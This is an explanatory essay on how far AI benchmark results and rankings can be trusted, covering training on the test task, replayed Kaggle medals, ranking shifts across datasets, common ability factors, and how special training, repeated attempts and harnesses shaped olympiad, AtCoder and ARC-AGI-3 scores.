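A model can gain an advantage without having seen any test items if its developer has trained it on many similar ones. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task" and don't consider it cheating. A developer might add multiple-choice questions to the training data, or choose the mix of data that gives the best benchmark results.

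They compared 56 language models on two tests: MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and the school arithmetic problems of GSM8K. Bigger models with more training data do better, so the comparison had to allow for the computation that went into each model. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated this as C ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens and fitted the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

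Here A is accuracy, r is the accuracy of random guessing, and c is the point at which a model starts to do better than guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023, when developers began to report such practices, and 0 for older ones. θ is the lead of the newer models over older ones that used the same amount of computation, and it was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

Then they gave every model the same extra training, on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU or 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models improved greatly, the newer ones much less, and the lead vanished. To check the explanation, they also created such a lead on purpose by giving some of the older models extra training and comparing them with the originals.

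| Comparison | Test | Lead before equal preparation | Lead after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones | MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| Newer models over older ones | GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Older models with practice over the same models without | MMLU | 8.6 points | 0.6 points |
| Older models with practice over the same models without | GSM8K | 22.3 points | 0.6 points |

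None of the leads in the last column is statistically significant. Accuracy still rose steadily with computation after so much practice, so the practice did not make all models score alike regardless of ability.

Memorised answers are an unlikely cause of newer models' lead on MMLU. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested models on two other question sets, ARC Challenge (unrelated to ARC Prize) and HellaSwag. Newer models had no advantage in the usual format, where the model's answer is the option it rates as the most probable continuation of the question. When the same questions were presented with lettered options, as in MMLU, the newer models took a clear lead. If they had memorised the answers, they should have led in both formats, so they had apparently become better at multiple choice instead.

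Whether such a lead is false depends on what people infer from it. Someone who wants a model for multiple-choice questions should pick the one that answers them best, even if it was trained on similar questions. But it would be wrong to conclude that the newer models had learned more from the same amount of computation.

Equal preparation is hard to arrange. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) found that one model's score on a mathematics test varied by over 16 points depending on which 1,000 examples it practised on. Their alternative needs only one solved example. The model practises on that example until it has learned the format, then attempts the test questions many times without seeing the answers. Training rewards the attempts that match the model's most common answer to each question.

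Wang and Heckel applied this to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math, and to versions that other teams had trained further to reason better. Their reported lead over the original averaged 27 points. After equal preparation the lead almost disappeared, although DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's answers, stayed ahead. Wang and Heckel conclude that much of the reported gain came from familiarity with the task. That conclusion may be too strong, because their procedure is itself a form of reasoning training and could be teaching the original model what the others had already learned. They showed that the improvement carries over to held-out questions from the same test, but it would also carry over if the model had really learned to reason better.

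Developers can also train models to do well in human votes. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the data from Chatbot Arena, while 83 open-weight models together received 30%. When they raised the share of arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as judge. Singh and colleagues had already reported a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and arena results, but a correlation across ordinary models doesn't guarantee that human voters would also prefer a model trained specifically on arena data.

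The organisers of ARC Prize found signs of similar familiarity in late 2025, while testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC puzzles reach a language model as grids of numbers, and the instructions mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Yet the model's reasoning included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours that ARC assigns to those numbers. ARC Prize (2025) takes this as strong evidence that the model had trained on a lot of ARC data. The organisers couldn't tell whether Google had included the data on purpose, or how much it helped.

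The colour names are not evidence that private puzzles leaked, because anyone can learn them from the public puzzles. A leak is still possible. Chollet and colleagues warn that the semi-private puzzles have passed through the servers of commercial AI companies and so "carry some risk of leakage". The fully private puzzles have not passed through those servers.

This kind of practice is clearly common. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that the Qwen, Olmo, MAP Neo, StableLM, Gemma and Llama 3 models' own reports describe some form of it. How much it has helped the leading models of 2026 is unknown, because the study's 56 models date from 2024 or earlier and have at most 70 billion parameters.

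### Medals from contests that have already ended

Old Kaggle contests are convenient tests for AI agents because thousands of human results are available for comparison. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues at OpenAI collected 75 of them in *MLE-bench* (2024). An agent gets the task description and the data, trains its own models and submits predictions. A program compares its score with the contest's final leaderboard to determine which medal, if any, it would have won. In the original tests, the best agent earned a medal in 16.9% of the contests. With eight attempts at each contest, it earned at least one medal in 34.1% of them. Later agents do far better, including ML-Master 2.0, with a reported 56% in January 2026.

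A medal calculated this way differs from one won live, mostly in ways that favour the agent. Winners often publish their methods after a contest closes, so the model's training data may include descriptions of them. The agent can also use tools that didn't exist when its human rivals competed. In a live contest, a strong new entry on the public leaderboard spurs others to improve, but here the rivals' scores are already fixed. Chan and colleagues tested for the effect of prior knowledge by rewriting the contest descriptions to make them harder to recognise, and the agent they tested did about equally well. That is reassuring about one 2024 model, but not about later models with more recent training data.

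The test items may differ as well. Kaggle often keeps the original test labels secret, so Chan and colleagues usually had to make a new test set from the published training data. Rebuilding the ImageNet test set did little to change the ranking because every model was scored on the new set, but in a replayed contest only the agent is. If the new items are slightly easier, the agent's score rises while the medal thresholds don't change, and on a crowded leaderboard that small difference could be enough for a medal.

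Grosnit, Maraval and colleagues (2024), mostly at the Chinese company Huawei, used medals of this kind to report that their Agent K had performed at the level of a Kaggle Grandmaster, the site's highest rank. They credited it with the equivalent of six gold, three silver and seven bronze medals. A human competitor needs five golds for the title, at least one of them won alone. But Kaggle did not award Agent K these medals in live contests. Failures also don't count against an entrant, who can therefore get closer to the title just by entering more contests. When the same team rated Agent K against 5,856 human competitors on its overall results, it came in the top 38%, which is good but far from what "grandmaster" usually means.

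MLE-bench uses closed contests, so every medal on it has this weakness. Running the same agent on closed and live contests of the same type would show how much hindsight improves its results.

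## Whether rankings carry over to other data and tasks

A competition lead can be legitimate and too large to be luck, yet hold only on the data the organiser chose. Researchers test how far a lead extends by scoring the same models on a second test and comparing the two rankings.

Studies that compare model rankings on two tests usually report a rank correlation. A common one, Kendall's tau, is the share of model pairs that the two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated rankings.

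Suppose five models finish in the order A, B, C, D, E on one test and B, A, C, E, D on another. Two of the ten possible pairs, A–B and D–E, change order, so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. That is fairly good agreement, but the winner has changed. In a field of 50 models, which make 1,225 pairs, swapping only the top two leaves tau at 0.998. A high tau means that models that rank well on one test tend to rank well on the other, but it is weak evidence that the same model wins both.

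### How medical imaging contests change winners

A winner can lose its place even on the contest's own data. *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care* (Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 150 contests held through 2016, which included 549 tasks. Most tasks were segmentation, in which a program outlines something in a scan, such as a tumour. The organisers used 97 different scoring rules and seldom explained their choice.

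Maier-Hein and colleagues re-ranked the entries in segmentation tasks from 2015 using different scoring rules. One common measure is the Hausdorff distance, the greatest distance from any point on one outline to the nearest point on the other. A single stray pixel can distort that score, so some organisers ignore the largest 5% of distances. In one task, this small change moved the program in tenth and last place to first.

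Rankings also depend on who drew the reference outlines. Some organisers had outlines from several annotators, which allowed 13 comparisons between pairs of annotators. Switching from one annotator's outlines to the other's changed the ranking in eight of the 13 comparisons with the trimmed Hausdorff distance, but in only two with the Dice coefficient, which measures how much two regions overlap.

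The median task had only 20 test cases, so each case had a large effect on the results. Maier-Hein and colleagues drew new samples from the test cases, with repeats allowed, and ranked the teams again on each sample. With the Dice coefficient, the winner was stable in only 21% of the tasks. In the median task, 15% of the other teams came first in at least 1% of the samples, though that is a lenient threshold. An earlier version of the paper, *Is the winner really the best?*, describes a task in which two-thirds of the losing teams could each have come first if a single test case had been removed.

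ImageNet's much larger test set makes its rankings more stable. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, ImageNet models rank in largely the same order whether they get one guess per image or five, although the number of guesses affects the gaps between models more than their order.

Small test sets are also common in research papers that announce a new best method. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from a leading 2023 conference. More than 80% presented their own method as the best, but at most 13% supported that claim with a significance test. In the classification papers, the median lead was one percentage point and the median test set had 500 images.

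A one-point lead on 500 images is a lead of five images. If one model is right and the other wrong on 10% of the images, the lead has a standard error of √(0.10/500) = 1.4 points. With no prior reason to favour either model, there is a 24% chance that the leading model is no better than the other. For the same one-point lead on 4,000 images, the standard error falls to 0.5 points and the chance falls to about 2%.

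Christodoulou and colleagues made this kind of calculation for every paper. Because papers rarely report how often two models are right on the same images, they had to estimate this from other datasets. The chance that the claimed lead was false exceeded 5% in 86% of classification papers and 53% of segmentation papers. It exceeded 30% in 58% of classification papers and 25% of segmentation papers. These percentages measure how many papers had weak evidence rather than how many made false claims, since a claim with a 10% chance of being false is still probably true. But the calculation doesn't adjust for selection, so if a team tried many versions and published the best one, its evidence would be weaker than its figures suggest.

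*Confidence intervals uncovered* (2024) reports that confidence intervals in medical imaging are mostly wider than the gains that papers claim. A gain smaller than the interval can still be real, because the choice of test scans affects two models' scores in much the same way when both are tested on the same scans. *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results* (Wiesenfarth, Reinke and colleagues, 2021) presents free software that shows contest organisers how uncertain a ranking is.

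### From ImageNet to new image tasks

The ranking of models on ImageNet also held when Recht and colleagues collected new test photographs, but those came from the same website and fell into the same 1,000 categories. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) used data that differed more from ImageNet. It tested 16 networks that scored between 71.6% and 80.8% on ImageNet on 12 other datasets, with tasks such as telling apart dishes, birds, aircraft and textures. The table shows how closely ImageNet accuracy tracked average accuracy on the new tasks.

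| How the network learned the new task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| ImageNet network left as it was, with a new final classifier | 0.99 |
| ImageNet network trained further on the new task | 0.96 |
| Same design trained from scratch, all 12 datasets | 0.55 |
| Same design trained from scratch, five larger datasets | 0.86 |
| Same design trained from scratch, seven datasets with under 10,000 images | 0.29 |

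The 0.99 correlation holds only for networks trained on ImageNet with the same settings. When Kornblith and colleagues used networks that other developers had trained and published, the correlation was low and not significant. Some of those developers had used training tricks such as label smoothing, which teaches a network to be slightly less than certain of every label. The tricks changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a percentage point, but in this first way of reusing a network, they lowered accuracy on new tasks by about as much as replacing the best of the 16 networks with the worst. An entrant who adds such tricks to win a close contest can therefore make the network less useful elsewhere. The loss was much smaller when the whole network was trained on the new data.

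In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) asked whether a very different dataset would have favoured the same designs. They built one as large as ImageNet's training set, with 1,000 categories that ImageNet lacks, such as "cleats" and "batter". A program chose web pictures by their captions, and nobody checked the labels. They trained nine designs from scratch, from AlexNet, the 2012 winner, to networks of the early 2020s, and allowed each the same amount of tuning.

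The nine designs ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. Their accuracy was lower on ImageNot, at roughly 40% to 60% compared with 57% to 85%, but the best design was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets. The relative gains differ when measured by errors. The best design made about a third as many errors as AlexNet on ImageNet and two-thirds as many on ImageNot, perhaps because no model can predict the label of a mislabeled image.

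The matching order is stronger evidence, though the choice of designs may have contributed to the match. Salaudeen and Hardt picked popular designs, and one that worked only on ImageNet is unlikely to have become popular. The result also applies to methods rather than trained models, because every network was trained anew on ImageNot's categories.

Results on practical tasks were less encouraging. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, took 19 networks trained on ImageNet and trained them further on six datasets that scientists, doctors or companies had collected for practical purposes, four of which came from Kaggle contests. The slope in the table is the number of points gained on the new task, scored from 0 to 100, for each extra point of ImageNet accuracy. It covers only networks with more than 70% accuracy on ImageNet.

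| Task | Slope | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Locating proteins in microscope images | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Naming animals photographed by automatic cameras | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Detecting skin cancer | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Diagnosing diseases of cassava leaves | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Grading eye damage from diabetes | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Classifying land use in satellite images | 0.00 | 0.05 |

A network that scores ten points higher on ImageNet would score about 0.2 points higher on cassava leaves. A flat line can mean that a task is too easy, and this probably explains the satellite images, where all but the weakest networks scored above 98.5%. It doesn't explain the eye images, where there was room to improve but a better ImageNet network didn't help. On Kaggle's private leaderboard for that contest, where a perfect score is 1, the winner scored 0.936, while a ResNet-50 network that Fang and colleagues had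 improved with larger images, extra data and altered copies of the training images scored 0.896. The deeper ResNet-152, which is better on ImageNet, scored 0.890 with the same improvements.

Part of the contrast with ImageNot comes from the range of networks tested. Fang and colleagues also saw strong trends when they included AlexNet and other weak networks, and the trends faded only among the better ones. But the range of networks cannot explain the contrast with Kornblith and colleagues' results, because their networks covered a similarly narrow range. Fang and colleagues also ruled out the number of categories and the amount of training data as explanations, and their set-up reproduced the strong correlation on CIFAR-10.

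They suspect the difference comes from the source of the images. All 12 of Kornblith's datasets came from the web, as did ImageNet and ImageNot, while the six practical ones did not. This explanation fits the averages but not every case. Microscope images of proteins look nothing like ImageNet photographs but had the steepest slope, while ordinary photographs of leaves had an almost flat one. For four of the six practical datasets, a network's average result on the other practical tasks predicted its rank better than its ImageNet accuracy did.

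### Trained models on shifted data

A hospital or mapping company often can't retrain a model every time its data change, so it needs to know whether the best model on familiar data will still be the best on somewhat different data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on familiar and shifted data. They first converted both sets of accuracies to the bell-curve scale that also fitted the rebuilt CIFAR-10 scores.

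The points often fell close to a straight line. R², the share of the variation in the new scores that the line accounts for, was 0.996 for the rebuilt ImageNet and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. For wildlife photographs from new camera locations, it was 0.88 among networks first trained on ImageNet but 0.54 among networks trained from scratch.

A different model can win on a new test even when a line fitted to the models' old and new scores has an R² of 0.99. The typical distance from the line is then √(1 − 0.99), or 10%, of the standard deviation of the new scores. If that standard deviation is 10 points, a model will typically land about one point above or below the line, and contest leaders are often closer together than that.

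In a task on detecting breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, a model's accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals gave little indication of its accuracy at a new one. The new hospital had supplied no training data, and hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs did not remove the variation.

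The ranking of models can even reverse on new data. In an experiment in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), the colour of handwritten digits was a partial clue to their labels in the training data and a weaker clue in the new data. Models that did better on familiar digits also did better on the new ones when few training labels were wrong, but did worse on them when many were wrong. In a similar experiment with satellite images, models that did better on familiar images again did better on new ones if training stopped before the models had fitted the wrong labels. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that a stronger misleading clue makes the relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data more curved.

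These experiments suggest that the order of the models holds when the new images are harder but the same features still identify the objects, and becomes unreliable when a clue that worked in training stops working. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports reversals in real data as well. When the order reverses, a developer who chooses models by accuracy on familiar data would miss the ones that do best on new data. Nobody has shown how common such reversals are in practice.

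### Language models after equal preparation

Language models differ widely in how much they have already been trained on material relevant to a given test. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) measured how much this distorts rankings. It tested 61 downloadable models with up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks, first as published and then after giving every model the same training for each benchmark, using up to 50,000 of that benchmark's training examples. This produced 1,464 newly trained models.

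| Rankings compared | Average tau, models as published | Average tau, after equal training |
|---|---|---|
| All 276 pairs of benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Natural Questions, a trivia-style test, with the other 23 | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| The two mathematics benchmarks with each other | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Nine language-understanding benchmarks with each other | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Mathematics benchmarks with science benchmarks | 0.54 | 0.66 |

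A tau of 0.52 means that two benchmarks disagree about 24% of model pairs, and a tau of 0.76 means that they disagree about 12%. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs after the extra training. Before it, two mathematics tests agreed with each other barely more than a mathematics test did with a science test, so even a buyer who cared only about mathematics could not rely on one test to choose a model.

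The extra training might itself have created the agreement, for example if every ranking now reflected only how well a model responds to this kind of training. Zhang and colleagues checked this by measuring perplexity, or how badly a model predicts ordinary text, on articles, forum posts and papers from 2025, which none of the models could have seen. For models without instruction training, perplexity *before* the extra training agreed well with the benchmark rankings *after* it, with an average tau of 0.78. For models that developers had already trained to follow instructions, the average was only 0.51, because that training also changes perplexity. So at least for the first group, much of the common order existed before the extra training. Wang and Heckel also got more consistent rankings on two mathematics tests with their own method of preparing models equally.

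The 61 models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, a factor of 200, and any sensible test would rank the largest above the smallest. An average tau of 0.76 across that range is therefore little evidence of how consistently benchmarks would rank two leading models of similar size. Zhang and colleagues also excluded five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models had failed to improve with training, which may have made the agreement look stronger. They dropped a sixth benchmark because its original ranking conflicted with nearly all the others, probably because of how the harness worded the questions. Keeping it would have made the agreement before training look even worse.

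The study also excludes the strongest commercial models, which outsiders often cannot train. Its result is about how well a model could perform after further training, which matters to a company choosing a model to train. Someone who plans to use a model as published still needs to test it in that form.

### What a common factor means

If all the benchmarks rank models in nearly the same order, one number per model should be enough to reproduce most of the scores. Principal component analysis finds the best such number for each model and the share of the variation in scores that these numbers account for. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, this share rose from 70% to 86% when the models received equal training, and from 74% to 93% for the Qwen models alone. Models whose original training used more computation also tended to have higher numbers.

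Other analyses found a dominant factor without extra training. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports a share of 79.4% for a set of leading models.

The share of variation explained by the first principal component reflects how strongly the tests correlate. If every pair among k tests has the same correlation r, that share is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k, or 80% for 12 tests with a correlation of 0.78. A model's general level then predicts its score on a typical benchmark quite well, but with an error of about 45% of the standard deviation between models (√0.2 ≈ 0.45). If scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 10 points, the prediction is typically off by 4 or 5 points, more than the usual gap between first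 and second place.

Because scores on these benchmarks share a common factor, a model that leads by a wide margin on one will probably do well on the others. But the common factor doesn't show that the models have a single underlying ability. Among children aged four to fourteen, shoe size and vocabulary correlate because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Scores in arithmetic, law and programming could likewise rise together because larger models with more training are better at everything, even if each skill develops separately. A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by training a model further in one skill and checking whether the others improve.

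The factor also depends on which tests go into the analysis. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a first component that explains 90% of the variation across 19 models, but on only five benchmarks. One of the five, the programming benchmark HumanEval, had a correlation of just 0.04 with MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge benchmark outside the set. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews an earlier analysis of 29 models that found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension had correlations of 0.43 and 0.51 with the other two.

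Creativity may be another partly separate ability. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six creative domains, and one factor accounted for 81.5% of the variation. The figure was still 76.8% after removing what a measure of reasoning could predict. So models that are equally good at reasoning seem to differ consistently in how creative their answers are, although some of the remaining variation could reflect general ability that the reasoning measure missed.

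If general capability means competence on tasks a model was not prepared for, the largest gap in this evidence is the tasks that no benchmark includes. A factor describes differences between models on the tests they took. If every model failed at running a small business for a year, that task would show no differences between them, and adding it to the analysis would not weaken the factor.

### Rankings as the product of benchmarks

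In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt concludes from the vision results that rankings, not scores, are the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks. Accuracy figures change with every new dataset, even a similar one, while the order of models often stays the same. On this view, ImageNet succeeded because researchers could use it to identify which designs to build on, even though its accuracy figures did not hold on other datasets.

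The argument is persuasive for choosing among methods, provided the gaps between them are large and the new data are similar. Fang and colleagues' results limit how far it applies even in vision. Hardt himself says that the stable rankings of the ImageNet years do not extend to leaderboards that combine many language tasks, where adding weak models can change the order at the top.

Adding models to a comparison can reverse the order of two models' average ranks, even if neither model has changed. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks and loses on a third, so A's average rank is (1 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1.33 and B's is 1.67. Suppose two weaker models are then added, and they finish below both A and B on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third. A's average rank becomes (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2, while B's stays at 1.67, so B now ranks ahead of A.

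A ranking also doesn't show how well each model performs in absolute terms, which many users of a test need to know. A clinic that wants to screen patients for eye damage has to know how many cases a program will miss, and the best of 20 programs may still miss too many. A safety assessor has to know whether a model can help someone break into a computer network, and the model in fifth place may already be capable enough to be dangerous. Salaudeen and Hardt accept this limit, warning that their finding should not be taken to show that benchmarks yield valid scores of a model's capabilities.

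Absolute performance levels do not carry over. The best network's accuracy fell from 85% to 60% on ImageNot, though its rank stayed the same. A ranking from someone else's test can help the clinic decide which programs to try first, but the clinic has to test them on its own patients to learn how many cases they miss.

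## How special training, computing power and software produce a win

Many recent contest winners are systems built around a trained model, though studies that compare rankings usually treat each competitor as a single model. A team trains a model on problems like those in the contest, runs it hundreds of times on each problem, and adds a harness, the software that gives the model its tasks, stores its notes and runs its actions. If the extra runs or the harness produced most of the winning margin, someone who uses the same model without them will get much weaker results.

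### An olympiad score taken apart

Nvidia's Nemotron models show how much special training, computing power and software can each add to a score. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for each stage of the work on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics. The olympiad has six problems worth 100 points each, with partial credit for subtasks. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem.

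The smaller of their two models, Nemotron-3-Nano, began at 130 points out of 600 with one attempt per problem. The team improved its score in three stages:

1. They collected 22,000 problems from contests and programming websites. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger model from another company, wrote 1.2 million solutions with its reasoning, and Nano learned to imitate them. Its score rose to 280.
2. Nano practised on 2,847 of the problems, and the training rewarded only programs that passed every test. This step, a form of reinforcement learning, raised the score to 291.
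3. Nano wrote up to 200 programs for each olympiad problem. Software sorted them into ten groups of similar programs and submitted one from each group. Nano then saw the resulting scores and three of the earlier programs, and wrote up to 200 more. After five such rounds, which used up the 50 submissions, it had 468 points. The threshold for a gold medal was 438.3.

On these figures, training added 161 points and repeated attempts added 177. But the split depends on the order in which one counts, because the original Nano also does better with more attempts:

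| Model | One attempt per problem | Best results from 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Nano before contest training | 130 | 272 |
| Nano after contest training | 291 | 461 |

Training adds 161 points with one attempt and 189 with 200. Increasing the attempts from one to 200 adds 142 points before training and 170 after it. Neither earned the medal alone, but each added slightly more points when combined with the other. The rounds of correction let Nano reach the bottom right figure with 50 submissions instead of 200.

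The amount of search can also change which model scores higher. After the first round, with ten submissions per problem, Nano led Nvidia's much larger Ultra model by 361 points to 344. After all five rounds, Ultra led by 502 to 468.

Most of the gain from the special training came from other companies' models. With one attempt per problem, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about 332 points, more than the trained Nano. GLM-5.2, another general model, scored about 396, while Ultra reached only 356 after training on GLM-5.2's solutions. So the contest training narrowed the gap between the weaker models and their teachers but did not close it, and the gold-medal scores depended on search.

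Ficek and colleagues built a version of Ultra for the 2026 olympiad. They stored the model's numbers at lower precision, which made it 3.7 times as fast but cut its single-attempt score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8% of the maximum. They accepted the lower score so that the model could make more attempts, and in the last round it wrote 1,000 programs per problem instead of 200. It also wrote programs that generated test inputs, and a script that ranked the candidate programs by how they handled those inputs.

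The system scored 535.4 points, compared with 498.27 for the best human contestant and a gold threshold of 361.12. It ran during the contest, before the problems became public, so it can't have trained on them. The team followed the contestants' limits on time, submissions and internet access, but used up to 760 graphics processors. The olympiad did not supervise the run or include it in the official ranking.

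The contest-specific search may have added little. In five later runs on the same problems, the standard five rounds of 200 programs averaged 521.72 points, with a range of 495.0 to 545.8 that includes the live score of 535.4. The lowest run was about three points short of the best human score, so the lead over the human winner is also less secure than the live score alone suggests.

Ficek and colleagues also tested their models on the 2025 finals of the ICPC, a contest for university teams, and on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of contest problems. Nano's success rate on one attempt rose from 16.9% to 51.0% on the ICPC problems and from 17.6% to 71.6% on LiveCodeBench Pro, so its new skill extends to other programming contests. Ficek and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold outside contests, which none of the three tests covers.

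Search also needs a reliable way to recognise a good answer, because more attempts are of little use once a wrong one has been accepted. At the informatics olympiad, a server scores each submission. At the mathematical olympiad, a team has to judge its own proofs before handing them in. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a Nemotron system that officially scored 30 out of 42 there in 2026, one point above the gold cutoff. It earned full marks on four problems and one point out of seven on each of the other two, although the models acting as judges had given credit to its proofs for those two as well. The system used about 2.31 billion tokens and 4,800 processor-hours on the contest, but it stopped making progress before the deadline.

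### A general model at AtCoder

OpenAI says it did much less special preparation for a programming contest it won in July 2026. At the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan, its system played an exhibition match against the human finalists. It solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the runner-up scored 4,300. No human solved the third or fifth problem.

In The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*, Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, describes the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released that week, with a small harness that let the model use more computing power during the contest. The system had no internet access. OpenAI has also stressed that it did not train its earlier contest systems for the particular contests they entered.

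This is better evidence of general ability than Nemotron's score, because customers could soon use a comparable model for many other kinds of work. But a small harness can use a lot of computing power. Problem D took the system about three hours and several failed attempts, whereas in OpenAI's tests on earlier contests it had typically solved everything in under an hour. A customer who asks GPT-5.6 a hard question once should not expect the same result. And a model that nobody trained for AtCoder may still have learned from thousands of older contest problems, which are widely available online.

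### Memory between moves on ARC-AGI-3

OpenAI chose the harness for the AtCoder match, whereas the organisers chose it for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzle games. Their choice had a very large effect. Players get no instructions and must discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with a human baseline.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how the official harness lowered its models' scores. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

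OpenAI then turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's earlier reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a conversation that gets too long. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI argued that evaluations should use these settings because they match how people use its models.

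OpenAI's explanation is convincing, even though the company had an obvious interest in a higher score because Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had just set a record on the benchmark. A game that rewards learning from experience is a poor test of a model that loses most of its experience after every move.

There is also a good case for giving every model the same simple harness, because a harness can contain the solution. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game with a harness hand-built for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The first score mostly measured the harness designers' work. Using the same harness for every model rules out this kind of help and lets anyone see what each model received.

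The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes François Chollet, who devised the ARC puzzles and co-founded ARC Prize, on which kinds of help are acceptable. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings open to all of a company's customers. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but said this was acceptable if the organisers clearly reported settings and costs.

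ARC Prize now publishes results for two harnesses. With the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other, called the provider adapter, uses the company's own features for keeping reasoning and summarising long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave the first such pair of scores in September 2026, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports newer ones from December:

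| Model | Games | Standard harness | With retained reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Semi-private | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Semi-private | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The last figure for Fable comes from ARC Prize's *Results* list, which does not show which harness was used. The figure is probably an adapter score, because the list's figures for Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 match their adapter scores.

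Fable leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 10.9 points with the standard harness, equivalent to perfect scores on six more of the 55 games, but trails it by 2.3 points with adapters. The winner may therefore depend on the harness, though ARC Prize runs each test only once, so the 2.3-point gap could easily be noise. Several models score close to 100% with adapters, so only the standard harness still separates the leaders. Adapter scores are more relevant to a customer who wants an agent for long tasks, because adapters work more like the companies' own products.

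The effect of the harness also depends on reasoning effort, and GPT-6 Astra's two headline scores come from different effort levels. At medium effort, the adapter raised the model's score from 38.6% to 98.4%, a gain of 60 points. At maximum effort, it raised the score from 62.7% to 98.6%, a gain of 36 points. More thought before each move apparently made up for some of the lost memory. It also reduced the number of actions the model needed, which cut the cost of the full test on the standard harness from $48,090 at medium effort to $26,098 at maximum effort. With the adapter, the test cost $17,332 at maximum effort.

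The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the adapter's role in its headline. The adapter contains no information about the games and mainly preserves what the model has worked out. Astra needed this memory to reach 99.9%, but the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with the same kind of help. ARC Prize says GPT-5.6 Sol's games were harder than the semi-private ones, but that is unlikely to explain a 60-point gap.

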